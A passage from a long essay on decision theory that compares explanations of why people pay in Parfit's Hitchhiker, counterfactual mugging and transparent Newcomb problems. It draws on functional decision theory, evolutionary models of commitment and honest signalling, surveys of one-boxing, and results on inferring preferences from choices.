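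People who pay the driver but take both boxes are not following FDT, though they might be wrong not to. They could still be following another unusual decision procedure. Gauthier's constrained maximiser would also pay the driver and take both boxes, because she has an agreement with the driver but not with the predictor. This pattern of choices is therefore evidence against the explanation that people pay because they follow FDT, but not against the explanation that they pay because they are constrained maximisers.

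People who would leave the $1,000 in the box are better evidence for an FDT-like procedure than people who would pay the driver, because kindness and honesty give them no reason to leave it. Yudkowsky and Soares would leave it, though they admit feeling some temptation to take both boxes when they imagine seeing them full. They resist because 99 out of 100 people who would give in find box B empty.

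### Paying after the coin has landed

Someone who leaves $1,000 in a transparent box has at least received $1,000,000. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) removes this benefit as well. Omega tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. You know that Omega is honest. Your payment will change nothing else, and you will never meet Omega again.

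Before the toss, a person who would pay can expect

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and a person who would refuse can expect nothing. Omega doesn't have to be a perfect predictor for this to favour paying. If it is right about payers and refusers alike with probability *p*, a payer can expect 5,000*p* − 50 dollars and a refuser 5,000(1 − *p*), so the payer does better if *p* is above 0.505.

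If you had heard about the offer in advance, you could have signed a contract to lose $1,000 if you didn't pay. But you learn of the offer and the result of the toss together, so it is too late to bind yourself. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, CDT and EDT agents refuse and a UDT agent pays. An FDT agent pays for the same reason she pays the driver in town.

You have made no promise, and Omega has done nothing for you, so honesty and gratitude give you no reason to pay. A comment on Nesov's post shows how easily a variant of the problem can bring such reasons back. While you were out, a lottery company came to your house selling its last two tickets for $100 each, one of which was worth $10,000. Your neighbour Bob bought one for you, but he picked the wrong one, and now he would like his $100 back. Another commenter thought that you owed it to him. But Bob is a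 friend, you may want him to do such things again, and unlike Omega, he spent his own money on you. His purchase also didn't depend on a prediction that you would repay him. Feeling that you should pay Bob is therefore little evidence that you should pay Omega.

Nesov's case also weakens the argument that payers do better. In the hitchhiker's problem, nearly every payer who gets to the cash machine is alive because she is a payer. In the mugging, every payer whom Omega asks for money ends up $100 poorer than a refuser in the same position. Only payers whose coin landed heads benefit from being payers. According to LessWrong, Nesov observed that the slogan "Rationalists should win", which people often use to defend paying, could also support keeping the money.

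Some of Nesov's commenters replied that you should want to be the sort of person who pays, and that you aren't that sort of person unless you pay when the time comes. One imagined Omega appearing to apologize and explain that it would have given you $10,000 if you had been a payer. You would surely wish you had been one. But as another commenter objected, Nesov's coin has already landed tails, and becoming a payer now cannot bring back the chance of heads.

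People's answers also depend on how the problem is phrased. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky has argued that most people would pay if Omega regularly made such offers in their world. But if Omega comes back, paying today may cause it to expect payment next time, which could win the person $10,000, so even a CDT agent might pay. People who change their minds for this version may simply be responding to possible future gains.

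The social setting may also matter. When commenters replaced the $100 payment with the murder of fifteen people, one of them felt much less uncomfortable after imagining a world in which everyone faced such choices. The commenter concluded that this reluctance, which had seemed purely ethical, was partly social.

### Caring about the branch that did not happen

A defender of the payoff explanation can still say that the payer may care about how she would have fared if the coin had landed heads. If she values a dollar for that other self at more than one cent of her own, the $10,000 is worth more to her than the $100 she hands over.

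But if she follows CDT, caring about her other self isn't enough to make her pay. Her payment on tails doesn't cause Omega to do anything on heads, so she gives up $100 without helping the other self. She would also have to rank her options by another theory, such as EDT, because Omega's accuracy makes her payment evidence that Omega would have given her money on heads. In the hitchhiker's case, a change of values was enough, because paying the driver keeps a promise or repays a kindness.

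She could instead want to do whatever would have been best for her across both results of the toss. A CDT agent with this desire would pay. But this desire is UDT's advice restated as a preference, and nobody would attribute it to her except to explain why she pays.

On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. If the coin toss depended on such an event, a real version of you might be waiting in another branch for the $10,000. Caring about her would be a more ordinary kind of concern, close to caring about a twin. Nesov therefore stipulates that the coin lands tails in the overwhelming majority of branches, and that you don't care about the rest.

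Wei Dai suggests a more radical idea, that we can think of probabilities as degrees of caring. In the sum that gives $4,950, the 0.5 for heads would then measure how much you care about what happens if the coin lands heads, rather than how likely heads is. On the usual view, seeing tails should reduce this number to zero, but Wei Dai's view lets you go on caring about the heads world after you learn that you are in the tails world, just as someone who learns that she was born in France can still care about Spain.

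This lets us describe the payer as someone with unusual values, but it uses the same numbers as UDT. A UDT agent calls the 0.5 an old belief that she still chooses by, while someone who accepts Wei Dai's reading calls it a value. Neither would bet on heads after seeing the coin, and both would refuse to pay if the coin had been sufficiently biased toward tails. If the chance of heads had been one in a thousand, paying would have had an expected gain of only $10 from heads against an expected cost of $99.90 from tails.

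Simple concern for her other self doesn't depend on the odds in this way. A woman who feels for the self who missed out on $10,000 might feel just as sorry for her if the coin had been heavily biased towards tails. If people stop wanting to pay when the chance of heads falls below about 1%, the break-even point for these sums, sympathy for the other self doesn't explain well why they wanted to pay.

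A change to the offer can give a selfish person a reason to pay even if she doesn't care about other branches. Suppose Omega asks her for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives her $10,000 if she would also have paid on the other result. If she would pay on both results, she gains $9,900 however the coin lands. If she would refuse on both, she gets nothing. The two situations are so alike that she can expect to make the same choice in each. If she takes that link into account, she pays to get money she will actually receive, whereas Nesov's payer gets nothing in return.

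Another reply changes the payer's beliefs but leaves her values nearly selfish. If Omega makes its prediction by simulating you in detail, you can't be sure that you aren't the simulation. If you are, the coin really landed heads, and paying will cause Omega to give $10,000 to the real you. If you care about the real person as much as about yourself, a chance of about 1% that you are the simulation is enough to justify paying. Even a CDT agent could pay for this reason. But Nesov says only that Omega can work out what you would do, and it might do that without creating anyone who could wonder whether she was real.

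### A digit of pi instead of a coin

In another version, a mathematical fact replaces the coin. Omega picks a distant digit of pi that you have never calculated. It asks you for $100 if the digit is odd, and gives you $10,000 if the digit is even and you would have paid had it been odd. Half of the ten digits are even, so before you know the digit, the offer again seems worth $4,950. Omega then shows you that the digit is odd and asks for the money.

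This digit of pi could never have been even, whereas the coin could have landed heads. If the payer cares about the branch in which she would have received $10,000, she therefore cares about an impossible world. Someone might accept Wei Dai's suggestion for coins and still find it odd to give half of her concern to a world where pi has a different value. The procedure explanation also has trouble here, because an FDT or UDT agent has to keep counting a case that she now knows is contradictory.

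*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a follow-up to Nesov's post, is about what justifies the payer's probability of 0.5. With a coin, she can point to the time before the toss, when either result was possible, but with a digit of pi, she can point only to a time when she didn't know the answer. If she had a sister who had once calculated the digit, that sister would never have wanted to accept the offer, and would now keep her $100. Two people with the same values and the same decision theory could therefore give different answers because only one of them had already calculated the digit. Anyone who tells the payer to choose as her earlier self would have wanted must also say how much that earlier self should be assumed to know.

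### What surveys have asked

A search found no surveys of how many people would pay in the hitchhiker case, the one-cent version, the transparent boxes or counterfactual mugging, although some may exist. All the surveys it found were about the original Newcomb's problem, in which box B is closed.

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, has twice asked philosophers, "Newcomb's problem: one box or two boxes?" Its *Survey Results* give the answers from 2020. The LessWrong post *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* collects the earlier PhilPapers figures and those from a 2012 survey of LessWrong readers.

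| Respondents | Number | One box | Two boxes | Other or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy undergraduates (earlier survey) | 217 | 18.4% | 16.1% | 65.4% |
| Philosophy faculty (earlier survey) | 931 | 21.3% | 31.4% | 47.4% |
| Decision theory specialists (earlier survey) | 31 | 25.8% | 61.3% | 12.9% |
| Philosophers (2020) | 1,071 | 31.2% | 39.0% | 30.8% |
| LessWrong readers (2012) | 1,183 | 61.4% | 6.6% | 32.0% |

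The 2020 figures leave out 714 people who skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough. The LessWrong readers had mostly seen posts that argued for taking one box or assumed it was right, so their near-agreement may partly reflect what they had read.

Newcomb's problem has no promise and no rescuer, yet many of these people would give up a certain $1,000, which morality can't easily explain. But EDT also recommends taking one box when box B is closed, and both when you can see that it is full. The surveys therefore don't show how many one-boxers would still leave the $1,000 behind in the transparent version, or how many would pay Omega after a coin landed tails.

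Among people without philosophical training, the results conflict. *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem* summarises a collection of polls by Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein, who found that people outside philosophy leaned towards one box. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports one study in which most people took one box and another in which most took two. The researchers who ran these studies think the results differed because the later study did more to control for a belief in backwards causation. Someone who believes her choice can cause the box to have been filled may leave the $1,000 even if she has selfish values and follows CDT. Anyone who surveys people about the hitchhiker should therefore also ask whether they think paying in town could cause the earlier rescue.

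## How selection could produce people who pay

Most of our ancestors depended on other people's trust, although none of them met Omega, and trustworthy people may have left more descendants. If so, the hitchhiker pays because of something she inherited or learned. This doesn't settle whether she pays because of her values or her way of deciding, since selection could have changed either.

### Parents as hitchhikers

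*Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* compares natural selection to Omega. Only travellers who would pay get out of the desert, and in a species whose young need care, only animals that provide it have descendants. A parent is therefore like a rescued hitchhiker. She exists because her ancestors were disposed to look after their young, and looking after her own corresponds to the hitchhiker's payment, although doing so cannot cause her to have been born.

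Barta again offers two theories. In theory 2a, parents value their children's welfare as well as their own. In theory 2b, they value only their own welfare but are limited to decision theories that can survive natural selection. As with the traveller and Omega, he prefers the second theory because it is simpler. He doesn't deny that parents love their children, but he thinks that love may be what making a 2b decision feels like.

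One commenter objected that parenthood differs from the hitchhiker's deal, in which Omega examines the traveller and offers a deal, she accepts, Omega helps her, and she pays. Natural selection is a process, the commenter said, so it examines nobody. A parent also doesn't repay whoever gave her life, and her child never offered her anything. Barta replied that any process that lets through only payers plays the same role as Omega, and that the traveller in his version makes no agreement either.

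His reply explains why most surviving parents are carers, but it overlooks that the driver responds to what this hitchhiker will do, whereas selection has responded only to what earlier parents did. A mutation that makes a woman neglect her child never put her own birth at risk. Schwarz's reluctant father was in the same position, since his own father had not examined him.

The commenter also suggested a test. A hitchhiker doesn't pay a predictor who never gave her a lift, so if parental care is a payment, we would expect animals whose own parents did nothing for them to do nothing for their young. Barta granted that the first caring parent in a species would be a random exception, but argued that all her descendants would exist because of the trait and so would be in the hitchhiker's position.

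Perplexed, the commenter who had defended the payoff explanation, thought that biologists already had a better one. In 1964 William Hamilton showed that a gene for helping relatives can spread if *rb* exceeds *c*, where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number the relative gains, and *r* is how closely the two are related. For a parent and child *r* is 1/2, so a gene for parental care can spread if the child gains more than twice what the parent loses. The same rule covers help for siblings (*r* = 1/2) and cousins (*r* = 1/8).

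Hamilton's rule also shows that parental care has an ordinary future benefit, because the child survives and carries copies of the parent's genes. The hitchhiker's payment has no such benefit, so parental care is a poor example of selection favouring acts that come too late to help.

Perplexed's own example is closer to Parfit's Hitchhiker. A bee lands on a red flower because of its colour, and moves the pollen before she finds out whether there is any nectar. Making nectar uses up some of the flower's resources. But the surrounding flowers are its siblings, so if its genes make it withhold nectar, the whole field does the same, and the bees leave for the white flowers next door. Providing nectar, the equivalent of the hitchhiker paying, can therefore spread without anybody predicting anything. It is still vulnerable to a single mutant that withholds nectar while the rest of the field provides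 it, since the mutant gets its pollen moved and saves the nectar. Flowers that provide nectar are safe only if their neighbours share their genes or the bees can tell one flower from another.

Commenters also asked which decision theory selection was supposed to have produced. Barta answered that any theory would do if it led people to pay. His list of survivors includes people who feel bound by honour, feel grateful, fear hellfire, or simply like sending money to beings such as Omega. This makes his argument about selection hard to refute, but it removes much of the support for theory 2b. Honour and gratitude are the motives the payoff explanation relies on, and a traveller who has them passes the test as easily as one with an unusual decision theory.

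### A conscience that shows

The economist Robert Frank gave a more detailed account of how selection could change people's values in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987). He starts with the example of blushing, which is embarrassing for someone caught in a lie. But being known as a person who blushes can be a great advantage. Parfit's transparent man also shows when he is lying, but he has no conscience to make him pay, so the driver can tell that his promise is false and refuses to give him a lift.

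Economists usually take people's tastes as given, but Frank's model explains them by their usefulness when people need to commit to something they will later not want to do. In one of his examples, described in Prospect magazine, two friends consider opening a restaurant. One would cook and the other would keep the books. Each could easily cheat the other and neither could enforce honesty, so two purely selfish friends would never open it. *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) summarises Frank's argument in his later book, *Passions Within Reason*, that guilt restrains people who would gain by cheating, and that anger makes people punish cheats even when they lose more by punishing than they recover.

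A conscience helps its owner only if other people can detect it. Frank supposes that people differ in some visible trait, such as how readily they blush, and that honest people show it more strongly on average. If everyone could read the trait perfectly and without effort, honest people would deal only with each other. Frank points out in *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators* that cheats could then cheat only other cheats, and would do badly. Honest people would eventually replace them.

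Scrutiny takes effort, though, which allows some cheats to survive. Multiplying Gauthier's earlier payoffs by $600 gives two honest partners $400 each and two cheats $200 each, while a cheat who exploits an honest partner earns $600 and the partner gets nothing. Suppose an honest person can pay $100 to examine possible partners closely enough to be sure of finding an honest one. She then earns $300. If she instead trusts whoever comes along, she earns on average $400 multiplied by *h*, the honest share of the population. Scrutiny is therefore worth paying for only if *h* is below 0.75.

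| Honest share of population | What honest people do | Honest person earns | Cheat earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Scrutinise | $300 | $200 |
| 0.50 | Scrutinise | $300 | $200 |
| 0.80 | Trust anyone | $320 | $520 |
| 0.90 | Trust anyone | $360 | $560 |

The population settles at about 75% honest people. Below that share, honest people earn more than cheats and become more common. Above it, they stop checking whether others are honest, so cheats earn more and honesty declines. If checking cost only $20, the honest share would settle at about 95%. If it cost $200 or more, honest people would have no advantage at any share.

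An unreliable signal makes it harder for honesty to get started. Suppose 90% of honest people look honest, and so do 20% of cheats. If one person in a hundred is honest, only about 4% of those who look honest are. An honest person who could earn $200 by working alone should trust someone who looks honest only if the chance that he is honest exceeds one half, which requires about 18% of the population to be honest already. Kin selection could raise honesty to that level, because relatives have reason to treat each other well even before anyone can read faces.

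In the desert, payers could start to spread from a much smaller share of travellers, because the driver risks so little. If he spends $50 on fuel and would collect $1,000, he should rescue anyone who is at least 5% likely to pay. With faces as readable as in the last example, he rescues people who look honest once payers make up a little over 1% of travellers. Payers then escape nine times in ten and refusers only two times in ten, so payers spread quickly. But once payers reach about 30% of travellers, even a person who looks dishonest is 5% likely to pay. The driver now does best by rescuing everybody, and refusers come out $1,000 ahead. So a driver who cares only about profit would keep payers at around 30%. They could become more common only if drivers kept leaving suspicious-looking people behind even after rescuing them had become profitable.

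Frank's payers follow ordinary decision theory with a conscience added to their utility functions. This is why *Emotions as strategic signals* (2004) objects to his use of the prisoner's dilemma. It argues that emotions can commit people in assurance games, where each player wants to cooperate as long as the other does, but not in prisoner's dilemmas. If guilt makes both friends prefer running an honest restaurant to cheating, they are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. The paper calls for drastic changes to Frank's game theory and psychology but keeps his claim that emotions can serve as commitments.

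### Visible and hidden preferences

In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari developed the indirect evolutionary approach, a general method for studying such cases. People in their model do whatever best satisfies their preferences, but their material payoffs determine how many successors they have. A preference can therefore spread even if it sometimes leads people to act against their material interest, provided that others treat them better for having it. Güth and Yaari used the method to show how a willingness to reciprocate could survive.

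*Equilibrium Vengeance* (Friedman and Singh, 2002) applies similar reasoning to revenge, which it models as a part of utility that depends on a person's emotional state. Like paying the driver, taking revenge requires a sacrifice when the time comes and is useful mainly because others expect it. The model allows for mistakes both in how people act and in how they read each other.

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya proved more general results in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007). In their model, people are matched at random to play a two-person game and can have any preferences over its outcomes. If players can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other way of playing would give everyone a higher material payoff if everybody adopted it. Universal cheating in the prisoner's dilemma is inefficient, so it isn't stable. Newcomers could cheat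 the existing population, as its members cheat each other, but cooperate among themselves. They would do as well as everyone else when they met existing members and better when they met each other.

When preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, meaning no player could earn more by changing only her own choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is that everyone cheats. An honest person still gives up what she could gain by cheating, but nobody treats her any better for it because nobody can see that she is honest.

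Most of these conclusions also hold when preferences are almost always visible or almost always hidden. The one important exception is that a very small chance of seeing the other person's preferences can be enough to upset an inefficient equilibrium. Suppose newcomers cooperate whenever they recognise another newcomer, and each does so with probability *v*, independently of the other. With the restaurant payoffs, two newcomers who meet earn an average of $200 + $200*v* each, compared with $200 for everyone else. At *v* = 0.1 they earn $220, so cooperation can get started even when recognition usually fails, as long as the preferences people recognise are real.

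These models assume that everyone maximises her own preferences, so only preferences can evolve. They therefore do not show that selection favours changed values over a changed way of deciding. A theorist could equally well hold everyone's values fixed and let decision theories evolve.

### The problem of mimics

The economist Ken Binmore thinks accounts like Frank's mistakenly assume that people can reliably signal how they will behave, through involuntary facial expressions or in some other way. In *Why do people cooperate?*, Binmore (2006) calls this idea the Transparent Disposition Fallacy and finds it in both Frank's work and Gauthier's. He notes that Darwin considered the idea at length and rejected it, and that anyone can read about successful deceit in a newspaper.

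A commenter on Barta's post explained how mimicry would undermine selection for payers. An organism can pass any test like Omega's by merely fooling the examiner, and it does better than one that pays. Signalling in nature has been an arms race, in which another species eventually evolves to fake each new signal.

Suppose that in the restaurant example some cheats look exactly like honest people, so scrutiny is useless and honest people trust everyone. An honest person then earns $400*h*, and a mimic earns $600*h* + $200(1 − *h*), which is always $200 more. Mimics therefore spread whatever the value of *h*, unless the disguise costs them at least $200 per venture. In the desert, a refuser who passes for a payer saves $1,000, so her disguise would have to cost at least $1,000 per rescue to remove that advantage.

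Frank replied in *Passions Within Reason* that some signals are hard to fake. A blush is useful evidence because people cannot easily control it, and the feeling that causes it also restrains them from cheating. To have the blush without the restraint, a person would need a nervous system that separated the two. Whether selection could easily produce such a person depends on facts about human bodies, which we can't learn from game theory.

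In Frank's model, honest people also check more carefully when cheats are more common, which makes deception less profitable. This limits the number of cheats only if more careful checking can still expose them. People can also look beyond a person's face to how she has treated others when she thought nobody was watching. A mimic can pass this test only by behaving honestly most of the time, which means giving up much of what she hoped to gain.

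Binmore's newspaper evidence shows that deceit often succeeds, as Frank's model predicts, but not that faces and conduct carry no information. The hitchhiker needs very little of that information, because with her payoffs, being a payer is better if the driver rescues payers even 0.1% more often than refusers. Evidence that people can identify cooperators better than by chance would therefore support Frank if it held up against people trying to deceive. But it would not show that the advantage could last as mimics improved over thousands of generations.

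Binmore expects most people to make small sacrifices even for strangers, because nearly all members of a hunter-gatherer band were related. He explains larger acts of cooperation by habits that people learn in repeated dealings, where others punish cheats. When the anthropologist Jean Ensminger described a laboratory game about public goods to her assistants among the Orma, an East African people, they recognised it as *harambee*, the custom by which villagers contribute to projects such as a school. The custom had a punishment for contributing nothing and the game did not, but Ensminger thinks players may have followed the custom anyway.

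A hitchhiker might pay because she grew up where people who broke promises suffered for it. Binmore thinks it is not useful to describe people in an unfamiliar situation as maximising any utility function. If he is right, she may neither value paying nor follow a special decision theory, and she might stop paying after a few trips on which she refused and suffered no harm. Cultural or genetic selection would have shaped her habit for a different situation.

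### Decision theories in competition

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) varies how agents decide instead of what they prefer, with followers of functional decision theory competing directly against followers of other decision theories. Topper treats a decision theory as a deterministic algorithm, although an agent may choose to toss a coin if she would do so every time she faced that problem. He proposes judging the theories by how well they maximise expected utility, since arguments about which hypothetical worlds make metaphysical sense may never end.

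How well FDT agents do depends on whether they can tell which theory a partner follows. Suppose a share *f* of the population follows FDT, the rest follow CDT, and everyone wants only money. They meet at random and play with the restaurant payoffs. If FDT agents can recognize each other, they cooperate among themselves and cheat everyone else. They earn an average of $200 + $200*f*, while CDT agents earn $200. FDT therefore spreads from any starting share, just as visible cooperative preferences do.

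Now suppose that nobody can tell which kind of agent they are meeting. An FDT agent has to make the same choice whoever she meets, and she knows that all the other FDT agents will choose as she does. If they all cooperate, each can expect $400*f*, and if they all cheat, each gets $200. So they cooperate if they make up more than half of the population. But CDT agents can then exploit them and earn $200 + $400*f*, which is $200 more than FDT agents earn. The share of FDT agents falls until it reaches half, when they start cheating too and everyone earns the same.

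An FDT agent in this example does the best she can for herself by her own theory but still leaves fewer successors than the CDT agents around her, because selection depends on relative earnings and her cooperation raises their earnings as well as her own. A decision procedure that others cannot detect is no safer from selection than a conscience they cannot detect. A detectable procedure also gives CDT agents a reason to learn to pass for FDT agents.

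### When selection would favour one over the other

Selection acts on what people do and on the resources they use to do it. If a conscience and a decision theory lead to the same acts and use the same resources, selection can't favour either one. A reason to think that selection produced one rather than the other has to come from a difference in behaviour or resources that arose often enough to matter. FDT agents and merely honest people clearly behave differently in the transparent-box problem, but our ancestors never faced it.

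Ordinary promises would sometimes have led honest people and FDT agents to act differently. Suppose a woman makes ten promises of $100 each. Eight are to people who helped her because they could tell that she would pay, and two are to people who would have helped anyway. An honest person keeps all ten. An FDT agent who cares only about money keeps eight and saves $200, if nobody finds out and she can tell the two kinds of promise apart. If telling them apart costs her more than $20 a promise, the honest person does better. One mistake could cost the FDT agent far more, because someone who can tell that she won't pay may refuse to help her.

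A high price for rescue favours FDT agents over honest people. An honest person can credibly promise to pay only until the price outweighs her dislike of breaking her word, whereas an FDT agent can credibly promise nearly as much as her life is worth to her. But selection could remove the honest person's disadvantage without changing how she decides, by making people mind breaking large promises more than small ones.

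Procedures also differ in how hard they are to run. According to Topper, EDT may suit a simple machine because correlations are easier to identify than causes. A robot vacuum cleaner that can only move and suck up dirt doesn't need an elaborate theory of what would have happened if it had turned left. Acting on a feeling of guilt is much simpler than following FDT, which is harder to run than either of its rivals because its followers must work out which other events depend on their own decision procedure.

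One of Barta's commenters guessed that evolution, being short-sighted, had made a quick change to people's utility functions when a better decision theory would have been more generally useful. Selection seems to have solved other problems in a similar way. People need energy, and their taste for sweet things is a simple substitute for calculating how much energy a food contains. Barta used the same example to argue that a motive need not feel like the advantage that produced it, so the kind of decision procedure he proposes might also feel like love or gratitude. The example makes a change of values plausible but doesn't rule out his alternative.

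If Frank is right about blushing, guilt may have another advantage, because a driver can see it. A selfish FDT agent may be just as certain to pay, but her certainty comes from calculation and might not show on her face. If drivers judge people by signs of feeling, they will leave her in the desert more often than someone who would feel guilty about not paying, and selection will favour guilt. She may do just as well if drivers judge by confidence or by a record of payment.

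## Whether behaviour can show which explanation is right

A hitchhiker who would feel guilty about refusing to pay and one who follows FDT can each hand over $1,000. In *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, Barta calls his two theories of the payment "observationally equivalent", meaning that nobody could tell them apart by watching the traveller, so he chooses between them by counting assumptions.

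Under theory 1a, the traveller values Omega's gain as well as her own. Under theory 1b, she values only her own gain, but can use only decision theories that pass Omega's test. Barta argues in a footnote that this limit isn't an extra assumption of theory 1b. He says both theories need it, because anyone who wakes up in town has passed the test, whatever she values. The limit follows from the story, and he doesn't count consequences of existing assumptions as new ones. So theory 1a has one more assumption than theory 1b, which is that the traveller values Omega's gain.

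But we learn very little about her from the limit. A rescue doesn't show how the traveller decides, just as an exam pass doesn't show whether a student understood the subject or memorised the answers. To predict what she would do if Omega asked for $5,000, a supporter of theory 1b has to say which decision theory she follows, and a supporter of theory 1a has to say how much she values Omega's gain. Once both have done so, theory 1b no longer looks shorter, because FDT takes much longer to explain than a dislike of breaking promises.

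### What a choice reveals

Perplexed, who defended the payoff explanation in the comments, also appealed to simplicity but reached the opposite answer, arguing that an explanation with both utilities and constraints uses two kinds of thing where one would do. Economists can also infer a person's utilities from her choices, a method called revealed preference. Perplexed asked another commenter, who liked the idea that paying Omega means accepting a constraint, whether they could construct a matching method of "revealed constraint".

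Perplexed thought that an observer could measure the separate motives by comparing how much a hitchhiker would pay a driver after making a promise and without making one. If a hitchhiker would pay at most $1,000 after promising and at most $300 otherwise, the promise accounts for $700, and liking the driver might account for the other $300. Perplexed said that the purely selfish utility function Barta attributes to parents, by contrast, would be hard to measure even in principle.

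Barta replied that actions don't fix a unique utility function. In his example, someone who reaches for an apple instead of an orange may like apples more, or she may like both equally but think she is more likely to get hold of the apple. Suppose an apple is worth 6 to her and an orange 5, and she is sure of getting whichever she reaches for. The expected utilities are then 6 and 5. They are the same if both fruits are worth 6 but she thinks the orange has a one-in-six chance of rolling off the table. The payment is ambiguous in the same way, because the payoff explanation changes the hitchhiker's utilities and FDT changes her probabilities.

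An observer could settle which explanation of the fruit choice is right by fixing the orange to the table and watching again. Similarly, an experimenter could vary how accurately the driver predicts whether the hitchhiker will pay, while keeping the promise the same. Barta's example therefore shows that one choice is ambiguous, but not that a series of choices must be.

He also complained that a defender of the payoff explanation can invent a new value for every choice that turns out well. In his version of the story, he said, this would mean valuing "keeping a promise that was never received". Perplexed found that version too unrealistic to matter, because real drivers learn what they need from a spoken promise. They never agreed about revealed preference, and Perplexed eventually suspected that both of them had misunderstood it.

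### A utility function for any pattern of choice

Barta's claim holds much more generally if utility can attach to a whole history, meaning everything that happens, including the person's own acts. Suppose a woman pays drivers on Tuesdays and refuses on every other day. We can assign each history a utility of 0, minus 1 for every act of hers that departs from this pattern. At each choice, she can follow the pattern and lose nothing further, or depart from it and lose at least 1. A CDT agent with this utility function would therefore pay on Tuesdays and refuse on other days.

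The same method works for any other pattern of choices. It yields a CDT agent who pays the driver, leaves the $1,000 in the transparent box and gives Omega $100 after the coin lands tails, as an FDT agent would. So no set of choices can refute the bare claim that people pay because of what they value. But we can't write down the utility function that explains what the woman does on Wednesdays until we know what she does.

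In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen studied a less artificial form of the problem and distinguished sympathy from commitment. A sympathetic person feels worse when someone else suffers, so helping him also helps her. A committed person chooses an act even when she expects another available act to be better for her. Sympathy fits the payoff explanation, while commitment seems to describe the rule-keeper, who pays and admits that she would be better off refusing.

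Sen's *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) describes a person who rules out the options her principles forbid and then takes the best of what remains. An economist can describe the same choices without mentioning principles, by using a ranking that puts every permitted option above every forbidden one. A hitchhiker who pays because a rule forbids refusing therefore makes the same choice as one who ranks paying highest.

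The ranking may have to change with the circumstances. In an example of Sen's, a polite guest takes nothing when there is one apple left, but takes an apple when there are two. She seems to prefer nothing to an apple and also an apple to nothing. To make her preferences consistent, the economist has to treat taking the last apple as a different outcome from taking an apple and leaving one. Similarly, keeping $1,000 after promising it to someone has to be a different outcome from just keeping $1,000. Sen thought that two descriptions could fit the same choices but explain them differently, so he did not conclude that principles are only preferences.

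The commenter who liked the idea of a constraint borrowed the philosopher Robert Nozick's term "side constraint", a limit on how a person may pursue her goals that isn't itself one of her goals. He or she thought it described how people usually refuse to break promises. Perplexed disagreed, because he or she had rarely met anyone who wouldn't break a promise if the stakes were high enough. Keeping a promise seemed to have a finite value, like anything else a person cares about. That is good evidence against an absolute rule, but a rule could also make an exception for extreme cases, and there is a limit to what an FDT agent will pay too.

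### Splitting a person into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat the problem mathematically. They are interested in whether a machine could learn what people want by watching them. They describe a person by two things. A reward function *R* gives a number to each act in each situation. A planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy π, which assigns an act to every situation. The observer knows π and looks for a pair that satisfies

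*p*(*R*) = π.

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return the same policy. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, since they assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

They give three especially crude pairs that always fit. Here they are for the hitchhiker:

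| What she values | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing, since every act has a reward of 0 | She pays regardless of reward |
| Paying has a reward of 1 and refusing 0 | She picks the act with the highest immediate reward |
| Paying has a reward of −1 and refusing 0 | She picks the act with the lowest immediate reward |

In the last row she hates paying and always does what she hates. The middle row is the trick from the Tuesday example.

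Simplicity doesn't rule out these pairs, though most people would find them silly and expect it to. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. A few extra lines of code are enough to compute the policy from such a pair, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the crude pairs contains little more than the policy, so it is nearly as simple as a pair can be. A sensible pair also has an opposite that is about as simple, in which the person wants the reverse of everything and pursues it backwards.

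Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a real person is more complex than the crude ones, because it has to record how far and in what ways she departs from rationality. Their results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which any chosen pair had a very short description.

The theorem weakens Barta's reason for preferring theory 1b, although it doesn't show which of his two theories is simpler, and neither is as crude as the pairs in the table. If attributing fewer values to the traveller made an explanation better, the best explanation would be that she values nothing and pays anyway. Barta presumably rejects this because he assumes that she wants to live. That assumption is sensible, but it doesn't follow from simplicity or from the fact that she pays.

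Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative. These assumptions are about which rewards a person is likely to have and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about what somebody wants and when she is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

We can still learn a lot from observation despite the theorem. If we assume that the hitchhiker is a CDT agent with a fixed dislike of breaking promises, one payment of $1,000 shows only that she would pay at least that much to avoid breaking one. We can find the most she would pay by raising the price until she refuses. But her payments can't show whether she is a CDT agent unless we also assume something about her values.

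### Whether payoffs are a record of choices

Binmore would settle this question by definition. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, quotes his view that if a player takes B when A is available, B has the higher payoff because she took it. On this view, it is nonsense to say that she took B because its payoff was higher. Binmore would include Sen's sympathy and commitment in the payoffs before analysing the game. If two people cooperated in what looked like a prisoner's dilemma, he would conclude that the game was not a prisoner's dilemma.

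This definition, like Perplexed's definition of utility, makes the payoff explanation true automatically, so a hitchhiker can't pay against her own payoffs. Her choice is the kind Binmore uses to construct payoffs, since the driver has already acted and she knows what each act will bring. But the definition doesn't answer the original question of whether she paid out of guilt or because of how she thinks about predictions. We would still want to know, and would now have to ask without using the word "payoff".

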